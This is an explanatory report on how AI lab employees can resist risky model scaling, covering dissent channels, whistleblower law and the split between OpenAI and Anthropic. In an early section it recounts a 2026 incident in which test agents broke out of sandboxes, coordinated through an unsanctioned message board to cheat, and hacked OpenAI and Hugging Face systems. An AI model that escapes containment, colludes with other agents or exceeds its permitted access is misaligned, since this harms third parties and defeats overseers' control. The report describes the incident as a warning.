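# Opposing dangerous scaling from inside AI labs: tactics, ethics and the cost of dissent

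## What are AI lab employees asked to oppose, and what gives them power?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many of their employees believe that the systems they are building could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and some have tried to stop or slow the work. They have argued with managers, signed letters, taken warnings to outsiders and resigned in public. A July 2026 letter drew more than 1,300 signatures from employees across the frontier labs, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories wanted tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI development.

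AI lab employees are asked to oppose dangerous scaling, which means making models more capable faster than the lab learns to understand, control or secure them. Whether a given step counts as dangerous scaling is usually disputed, often between close colleagues.

### Scaling, and who decides on it

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers after each error. Labs then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Scaling means training with more chips, more data and for longer. It appeals to labs because it is fairly predictable. Prediction error falls roughly as a power of the computing used, so each tenfold increase in computing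 cuts the error by a similar proportion. Developers can forecast the error before they spend the money, but they are much worse at forecasting what the finished model will be able to do, or what it will try to do.

Labs loosely divide their research staff into those who make models more able (capabilities research) and those who try to make them controllable, honest or harmless (safety research). Alignment research is the part of safety research concerned with models' goals. Safety research can also advance capabilities, so a safety researcher who wants no part in scaling may find that her best work has sped it up. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback is meant to make a model do what people want, by having people rate its answers and training it to favour the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano helped to invent the method at OpenAI, and it became a key technique behind ChatGPT,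 according to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

AI companies in the United States can start a large training run without a federal regulator's approval. The decision falls mostly to executives, who allocate the chips and staff. The board can replace those executives, and investors also have influence. Anthropic has published the most about its governance, because it had to file a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of its directors, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, as Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*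 At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practice across the company. Christiano, who is now a member, personally thinks the industry should probably slow down now.

Each lab also has a safety framework, a written policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the lab should have in place before it goes further. An objecting employee would most naturally cite this document, but the company writes it and can change it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose complaints Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when the company cannot give adequate assurance about risk.

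Spending commitments narrow the choice further. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company has already promised to pay for the machines by the time a particular training run comes up for discussion, so an employee who objects to the run is in effect objecting to the company's business plan.

### The people who fear it are building it

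Much of the current dispute goes back to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on computer-hacking tasks in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped and, without human direction, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were largely trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), whose organisation Redwood Research investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of models working on their own) used an unsanctioned message board to help one another, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier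 signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and both it and Anthropic paused some training afterwards.

On 8 September, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. A reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying, drew nearly as much attention. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than the cleverest people, and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes his statement and one from Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic and said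 that concern tends to rise with seniority. The Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, a qualification that many retellings left out. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop that people can no longer follow.

Other people in the field think this is badly overblown. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models and now the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and says extinction by AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport's reply to Hubinger, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that programs which repeatedly ask a language model what to do next cannot by themselves become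 superintelligent, because the models' abilities are too uneven. He says the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, agents that have hacking tools and few restrictions and run for days without supervision. He argues that the labs could stop building those tomorrow and lose almost no revenue.

The July incident supports Newport in part, since the models were running under reduced safeguards on a hacking test. It also counts against him because, by OpenAI's account, agents had begun leaving one another unauthorised messages in May, during training runs for which nobody had enabled communication. His claim about revenue looks weak too. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Newport and Hubinger mainly disagree about whether systems of the present kind can keep improving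 AI until it reaches superintelligence, and an incident involving today's models cannot settle that. But Newport still wants the labs to stop part of what they are doing even though he rejects the extinction claim, so a person can oppose a training run without sharing Hubinger's estimate.

A more cynical reading is that the fear is advertising. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) records that many people took Hubinger's post that way, since it came weeks before a stock-market listing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. He adds that the heads of the labs were giving the same warnings before they had companies.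 This is fairly strong evidence that the labs didn't invent the fear to sell products, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, describes such figures as gut feeling.

Some people have joined AI labs because of the dangers of AI. Joe Carlsmith spent years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy studying a set of hypotheses that someone there summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude.

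People inside the labs usually resolve the puzzle with the race argument. In its simplest form, a lab reasons that if it stops alone, its rivals will carry on and someone worse will take the lead. Suppose the chance of disaster is *p* if the careful lab leads and *q* if a less careful one does, with *q* larger than *p*. If the careful lab's withdrawal does not slow the others, it raises the chance of disaster from *p* to *q*. Marks gave fear of "less responsible" competitors and commercial pressure as the two reasons companies keep building. Nolan reports that Coxon, who rejects the race argument, described it in similar terms, saying that Anthropic's staff understand the risks and believe no rival would handle them as responsibly. Governments reason this way about countries. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in remarks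 quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

The argument holds only if the rivals really are worse, they would keep their pace whatever the careful lab did, and the careful lab's own products are not what is driving them on. Every lab can believe that it is the careful one, but they cannot all be right. Even senior people at the labs are uneasy about where this leads. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

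### What employees can use, and what holds them back

The usual terms for this situation come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people respond when a firm, organisation or state they belong to goes wrong. Exit means leaving. Voice means trying to change the organisation, whether by speaking to a manager, petitioning or appealing to outsiders. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps members from leaving, which gives voice time to work. A complaint carries more force when the person making it could credibly leave, but when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman also saw that leaving does not always protect people from the harm. A customer can escape a bad product by switching brands, but a researcher who quits a frontier lab is still affected by the models it releases.

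Voice and exit matter to a lab only if the employee has something the lab needs. The most obvious is skill. Few people have trained a model at the frontier, and labs pay accordingly. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares when the company listed in November 2026. That is about $44 million per employee, or at most about $17 million if the total includes the co-founders' stakes. Employees also know things that outsiders do not, because they work with unreleased models and see the near misses. In the Hugging Face case, a team inside OpenAI had noticed the agents' message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what it meant. A more insistent warning from that team might have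 mattered a great deal.

Employees also draw power from their credibility with the public. A lab can dismiss an activist more easily than its own head of alignment science. Hubinger's few sentences reached Wall Street and Washington and threatened to complicate the listing, The Information reported in *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*. The listing still went ahead and raised a record $81.3 billion.

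Anthropic's staff also have a formal vote, through a special class of shares that counts only on limited matters. They could use it against caution as easily as for it. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who spoke to NPR, imagines founders and staff allying against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests. Staff would have a financial interest in that vote because it would affect the value of their own shares.

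Those shares are the most obvious limit on dissent. Labs pay employees partly in stock that vests, meaning that they come to own it in instalments over several years, and anyone who leaves early normally forfeits the rest. Even vested shares may be hard to sell. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price. This makes it more expensive for employees to act on their beliefs, though it doesn't necessarily determine what they believe.

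Confidentiality agreements also limit what employees can do, because anyone who publishes company evidence risks a lawsuit. Most public warnings therefore arrive without the evidence behind them. Axios urged readers to take the September warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Most American employees also work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal, such as certain kinds of retaliation.

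The newest limit on employees' power is that the labs are automating research. According to NPR, METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and its researchers estimate that most of the acceleration now comes from the company's use of AI tools. If models do more of the work, a researcher who refuses to do it withholds less. Automation may give employees more power for a while, since each remaining person directs more of the output and is harder to spare. But a strike is a weak threat if models can do the strikers' work, so employees who plan to use their scarcity have reason to think about how long it will last.

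### What works, what is permitted, what is required

People who argue about internal opposition often confuse three questions: whether a tactic works, whether it is permitted and whether it is required. The first depends on evidence, such as whether the lab delayed the model, changed the policy or lost staff it needed. The second is moral and legal, and success does not settle it. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, might delay a lab and still be wrong. On the third question, giving up a fortune to protest may be admirable without being a duty, but refusing to take part in a grave wrong may be a duty even when someone else will soon do the work.

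The answers also depend on whether a call to use "any available tactic" against dangerous scaling is addressed to a lab as a whole or to the people in it. A lab answers to shareholders and directors, and its strongest excuse for continuing is competition from other labs. But it can halt a training run, publish what it knows, lobby for binding rules or offer its rivals a deal. A single researcher has no authority to do any of these things. She can argue, refuse, organise, warn or leave, but she is bound by a contract, and colleagues may take over her task. A lab might have good reason to keep going while one of its researchers has good reason to stop, or the reverse.

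## What can a worried researcher do short of resigning?

A researcher who thinks the next training run is a mistake has many options short of resigning. Roughly in order of increasing conflict, she can talk to her manager, write a formal dissent, turn down the work, refuse to sign a safety assessment, go to the board, talk to outside evaluators, speak publicly, report the lab to a regulator or give information to a journalist. Each step also takes the dispute to people who depend less on the lab's managers but usually know less about the model, so she has to explain and disclose more.

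### Getting an answer

A researcher can raise a concern with her manager, which requires only that the manager be willing to pass it on. Managers can fix a leaky test environment or postpone an experiment, but few can halt a major training run. A manager can also agree with the concern and do nothing, and the researcher may never learn whether anyone senior heard about it. The researcher risks little at this stage. At worst, she gets a reputation for being alarmist, which can hurt her when managers assign projects.

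A written dissent is harder to lose than a spoken one. It works best when it specifies the model, the evidence, the decision the researcher wants and her deadline for it. A request like "Delay the run until we know why the agents were leaving each other messages" calls for a yes or no answer, while a complaint like "we are going too fast" does not. Directors, regulators or a court may read the document later, which gives managers a reason to take it seriously, but also a reason to respond only in conversation so that their reply isn't on file.

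*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) distinguishes reporting channels from resolution channels. A reporting channel makes sure that leaders hear about a disagreement but puts little obligation on them to respond. A resolution channel has to work through the dispute and try to settle it.

Diplomats can use the US State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War, to send objections about policy to senior officials. Its long-standing rules entitle them to a substantive reply, but no independent panel decides whether they are right, and the secretary of state can read the message and leave the policy unchanged. That is defensible in foreign policy, where an elected government is entitled to set the policy.

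The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has a resolution channel called the Differing Professional Opinions process. An employee might use it to argue that a plant has an unrecognised safety flaw. A panel of three people, ideally experts from outside her chain of command, reviews the case, and she can appeal against the result. A surrogate can represent her throughout so that she stays anonymous. The Department of Energy has a similar process for technical disputes about safety, health and the environment, and its contractors can use it too.

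Hastings-Woodhouse wants the same for AI because the most important dissents are likely to be technical, but that is only partly true. A panel of engineers can establish whether a sandbox leaks, but researchers and their managers often disagree about whether a 5% chance of disaster is worth taking, and the panel has no special authority on that question. Even good procedures also go unused when people fear retaliation. This fear has often kept government employees from using dissent channels, and retaliation has occasionally followed even though most agencies forbid it.

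The labs' published policies mostly describe reporting channels. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, released in October 2024, offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and states that confidentiality agreements do not stop staff from going to government agencies. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy let staff anonymously report breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, and committed the company to investigate. It also ruled out non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise the company) that would keep people from raising safety concerns in public. Google DeepMind's staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which also forbids retaliation. OpenAI's policy covers every kind of misconduct, while Anthropic's was more specific to AI risk. But Anthropic's procedure dealt with breaches of the policy, so it did little to help someone who thought the policy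 itself was too weak. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised an independent panel to judge technical disputes.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers internally. Under the statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. However, the law does not require anyone to decide whether the researcher was right, and a lab can finish a training run between quarterly updates to directors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if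 only a small group can use the channel, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try.

### Refusing to take part

A researcher who wants to decline an assignment needs other work and a manager who will let her move to it. If she refuses with nowhere to move, the lab can dismiss her. Her refusal may cause a real delay if she is one of the few people who understand the training code. Otherwise the lab gives the task to a colleague. Moving to a safety team usually means giving up the least, since she keeps her job and her shares, but her research there may still help the lab to scale.

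American law gives a worried researcher very little help if she refuses a task. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. Two maintenance men had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor after a colleague fell through it to his death. An AI researcher who fears harm to the public, possibly years from now, would struggle to fit that fear into a rule about hazards at work. Even if she succeeded, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, she would win only the right to refuse her own duties, and the project would go on. Labour law treats a refusal differently when colleagues make it together.

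Some industries give staff far more power to halt work. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and "stop work" programmes are common in construction. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for a government-run AI project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. She concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power, and suggests a weaker version in which staff request a pause and a separate team quickly reviews the request. Private labs could adopt either version. An hour's halt would barely delay a run that lasts for months, and researchers would no longer have to win the whole argument before anyone took precautions.

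Withholding a signature is the closest thing many safety researchers have to that cord. Only people whose approval the lab's process requires can do this, such as those who assess a model before release. A refusal can delay a launch until someone more senior overrides it, or until the lab finds a more willing signatory or changes the procedure. Even then, a named executive has had to take responsibility for going ahead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a procedure that lets staff decline to endorse a document and attach their reasons, which managers must answer in writing.

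A researcher whose managers press her to sign something misleading is also in a stronger legal position than one who only objects to the pace of scaling. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so she needs evidence that the company knew, or should have known, that the statement was misleading.

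These refusals can end careers, though outsiders may be unable to tell whether a refusal led to a particular firing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation. Colleagues considering an objection will have noticed the timing, whichever account is true.

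### Directors and outside reviewers

Going to the board makes most sense when the researcher objects to the chief executive's own decision, because directors can overrule or replace him. She needs a way to reach them and evidence that a non-specialist can follow. The directors will probably ask management for its side, and management has more time with them and controls most of what they see. If they do nothing, she may have to keep working for managers who know she went over their heads.

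Outside evaluators can be easier to talk to than upper management. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine how independent reviewers could check whether a lab keeps to its own framework. They cite evidence from auditing that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from upper management, but warn that employees may also censor themselves. A researcher can use this route only if the lab has already invited reviewers and lets them interview staff. If she contacts an evaluator on her own, she may breach her confidentiality agreement.

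How much a compliance review can stop depends on terms the lab agreed to beforehand. Homewood and colleagues describe three options. The lab can carry on regardless of the findings (the "minimalist" option), delay certain steps until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. A compliance review also doesn't assess whether the framework itself is adequate, which they treat as a separate exercise. So a reviewer can help a researcher who knows that her lab skipped a required test, but can do much less for one who thinks the required tests are inadequate.

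Labs have honest reasons to limit what reviewers see, because a reviewer could leak or misuse it. A leak of model weights could be much worse than the 2019 Capital One breach, in which a former Amazon Web Services employee exploited a misconfigured firewall to steal customer data.

### Going outside

Some researchers speak publicly and keep their jobs, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did at Anthropic in September 2026. This takes credibility and a tolerant employer. Large companies usually control who talks to journalists or appears on podcasts, so their first penalty for bluntness is often to stop approving interviews. Ignoring an instruction to keep quiet is more dangerous. A public statement can change what politicians and colleagues think is happening, though it can't stop a training run by itself.

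Lab employees who want a global halt disagree about whether to say so publicly. Some argue that silence misleads policymakers, who take the scientists' calm as a sign that things are under control. Others argue that a few more voices won't shift a debate in which Nobel laureates have already spoken, while an internal memo might shift the lab. This second argument seems too pessimistic about public statements. Hubinger's post got the attention it did because he worked at a lab. But the argument is stronger for junior staff, because few outsiders would notice their statements and their managers certainly would.

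A researcher can report specific facts to a regulator, but in the United States it is hard to find one with the power to act on them. California's attorney general can pursue a breach of SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the lab has broken no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, and the state's emergency office, which receives the companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change course. No federal agency has established jurisdiction over these risks. The lab can reply that it is following its published framework, and the researcher may end up having accused her employer to an authority that cannot act.

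A researcher can take her concerns to the press, which reaches a wide audience at once. A reporter can confirm her story with other sources and withhold her name. Publicity can embarrass a lab into changing course or prompt officials to investigate. Christopher Wylie set off a series of federal inquiries by exposing how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles. But he risked liability for breaking his non-disclosure agreements, as Katyal recounts in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. An AI lab can likewise search for the source, dismiss her and sue. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone misuse it, so the choice of what to hand over matters as much as the decision to leak.

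### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

There are too few AI cases to say how often reporting goes badly. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers in other industries instead. They randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where information was missing, they gave a range whose lower end counts only confirmed cases.

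At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. Motives were usually mixed; at least a third of the cases involved a grudge, and 27% involved money. Because whistleblowers have an incentive to sound noble, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case before attributing motives. Another study also found that integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives of people who had sued drug companies, even though they stood to gain financially.

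Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, and the other half went straight to outsiders. By their last report, at least 83% had gone to an outsider. If managers ignore an internal complaint, the employee will probably take it outside the organisation.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Their employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of them, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, though it helped those of 17% to 30%. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

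An AI researcher can't work out her own odds from these numbers. Every case on the list involved a successful tip, and successful, famous cases are more likely to include a dramatic fight with an employer than cases nobody heard about. Beri and Baker acknowledge both problems, and think the low figure for anonymity comes partly from the sampling. The pattern of moving outwards is more reliable, since other research on whistleblowers has found it too. Another difference is that most of the 30 were reporting wrongdoing that people could recognise, such as fraud or safety violations, while a researcher warning about a model that doesn't exist yet has to persuade people that there is anything to report.

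### What the law protects

SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, such as a large developer ignoring its own published safety framework or failing to tell the state about a critical safety incident. For reports of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, it protects only "covered employees", whom *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read this to include a large share of a lab's staff or only part of its safety team. On the narrow reading, a capabilities researcher who reports something alarming in her own training run is protected only if it also breaks the law. Contractors are not protected, although labs often use them to test models. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

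The danger has to be large and of a particular type. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
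- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee can report such a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not explicitly protect her if she tells the public, even when the danger is imminent.

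If the lab punishes her anyway, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same had she not reported. This helps her because employers rarely write down that they are retaliating. A court can also block the punishment while the case goes on. The state can fine the lab at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a frontier lab.

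Suppose a researcher learns her lab skipped a test that its framework requires. She can report this to the attorney general without proving that anyone would have died. Now suppose the lab ran every test, but she believes the tests are too weak and the next model has a 5% chance of escaping control. Her colleagues say 0.1%. Training the model is legal and the lab has kept its promises, so she has to show reasonable cause to believe in a "specific and substantial danger" from an event that has never happened. The danger may also come from a later model that this one helps to build. She might win, but she would be taking a large risk with her career.

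Much therefore depends on what the framework contains. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a lab could break its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 largely closed that gap for the biggest developers. But a lab can still weaken its framework, as Anthropic did with its third version, if it publishes a justification. Scaling that would have broken the old version is then lawful.

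A researcher in a lab's New York office may be better protected than one in San Francisco. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person and nobody has broken a law.

Europe protects more people, because the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers contractors as well as employees, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, including when the danger to the public is imminent or the authorities have failed to act in time. The EU's AI Act extends those rules to reports of breaches of the Act, starting in August 2026 on its original timetable. A report still has to concern a breach, but the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic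 risks, so reckless scaling is easier to describe as unlawful there than in the United States. However, the Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it is doubtful that an employee in California could rely on European protection over a model that her lab uses only internally.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, and private-sector protections mostly apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap. It would protect people at AI companies who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists current and former employees and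 independent contractors among those it would cover. Sayidali and colleagues apply the test to the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether present law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack and warned the government. SB 53 would have been hard to apply, since nothing reported about the attack suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The federal bill would have given her a much better case.

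Even that standard might not protect the researcher with the 5% estimate, because the danger she sees may be substantial without being specific. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover her, but it would also cover almost anyone with a gloomy view of AI, and labs would object that it let people reveal their secrets on the basis of personal forecasts. That objection is strong against disclosure to the press but much weaker against a confidential report to an official.

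The federal bill has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still arguing over what else to put in the final defence bill. If Congress passes neither the original bill nor the amendment before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal under the new Democratic majorities.

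Congress could also weaken the legal protections Californians already have. The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on the most powerful models, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change.

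## What has happened to those who fought scaling decisions from inside?

The best-documented fights inside a frontier lab all took place at OpenAI. Staff and directors fought over who should control the technology, whether they could trust the chief executive, how much computing power safety researchers should get, and whether people would still be able to read the next models' reasoning. None of these fights was a direct demand to stop a training run, but the issues affect how fast a lab scales and who can stop it, so the fights are fair, if indirect, tests of internal opposition.

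### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. He did not oppose scaling, and argued in a 2017 internal paper, "Big Blob of Compute", that a model's intelligence depends mainly on its size. He told Fortune (2023) that the group around him believed models would keep improving as developers added computing power, but that scale alone would not make them safe.

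Amodei's first big fight was over OpenAI's funding. In 2017 its main funder, Elon Musk, was pulling away, and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, looked to governments to replace him. The Wall Street Journal's history of the split, which To Vima republished, says Brockman proposed selling artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at any intellectual task) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. That December he warned in an email that the plan would intensify an arms race, according to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of Kevin Roose's reporting for The Atlantic. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country.

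Amodei made the demand most directly related to racing during talks over Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's charter had a "merge and assist" clause, under which the company would stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. The most likely way to do that was for the other project to acquire OpenAI, so Amodei wanted to make sure that Microsoft could not veto a sale. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree.

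By then Amodei and Altman had stopped trusting each other. In 2018 Amodei had agreed to stay if Altman promised not to put Brockman and Sutskever in charge. He later learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. In 2019 Amodei asked for a promotion and got it. In an email to the board about the promotion, Altman wrote that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". At a meeting a few months later, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, also an OpenAI manager, of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. Both denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting.

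In late 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers of AGI and try to address them. He thought the right mix was 75% public good. OpenAI did not adopt it, and the Amodeis left with nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic. In talks code-named "The Divorce", the two sides had negotiated over how many employees the group could take, how long each company would refrain from poaching, and whether they could criticise each other publicly, as 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026) recounts from Roose's article.

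Most public statements were polite. In OpenAI's announcement (2020), Altman said he looked forward to a "collaborative relationship". Daniela Amodei told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something" rather than away. Her brother has been harsher. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, transcribed by CEO Interviews, he said that disagreement about safety "alone is not sufficient to leave", and that he left because he no longer believed OpenAI's leaders were honest about their values. The Journal's history gives a lot of space to status: who got the publicity, who was invited to meet Barack Obama, and whether Brockman could join the language-model project.

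These accounts can all be true. Anyone who expects AGI to be dangerous has good reason to care who runs the lab, so the quarrel about Brockman's job was partly about safety. But the case is a poor precedent for a researcher who objects only to the speed of training, because Amodei wanted to scale under different management.

Critics charge that Anthropic's founders made the race worse by leaving OpenAI and adding a competitor. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* says that OpenAI "ended up creating its most dangerous rival". Each company can now cite the other as a reason not to slow down. In Anthropic's defence, the same people would probably have gone on scaling models at OpenAI, and Google had the talent and chips to compete anyway. Anthropic also says it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held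 it back for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and Anthropic launched Claude the following March, so by this account Anthropic joined the chatbot race but did not start it.

Altman and Brockman kept control of OpenAI. The people who left gained far more say over their own lab than they had ever had over OpenAI, but they gave up any say in how it trained and released GPT-4.

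### The board that fired Sam Altman

Three years later, in November 2023, OpenAI's directors asked Amodei about returning as chief executive and merging the two companies, The Information reported. They had just fired Altman. The idea did not get far. The board contacted at least three other people about the job, and one of them, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, became interim chief executive.

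On paper, the board had the power to remove Altman. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and when it later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, the non-profit's board kept control of it. Microsoft had put in billions but had no direct say in governance, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* explains. The board's six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever (who was still chief scientist) and three outsiders (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). Sutskever and the outsiders voted Altman out. The public reason, given in OpenAI's announcement, was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this kept the board from doing its job.

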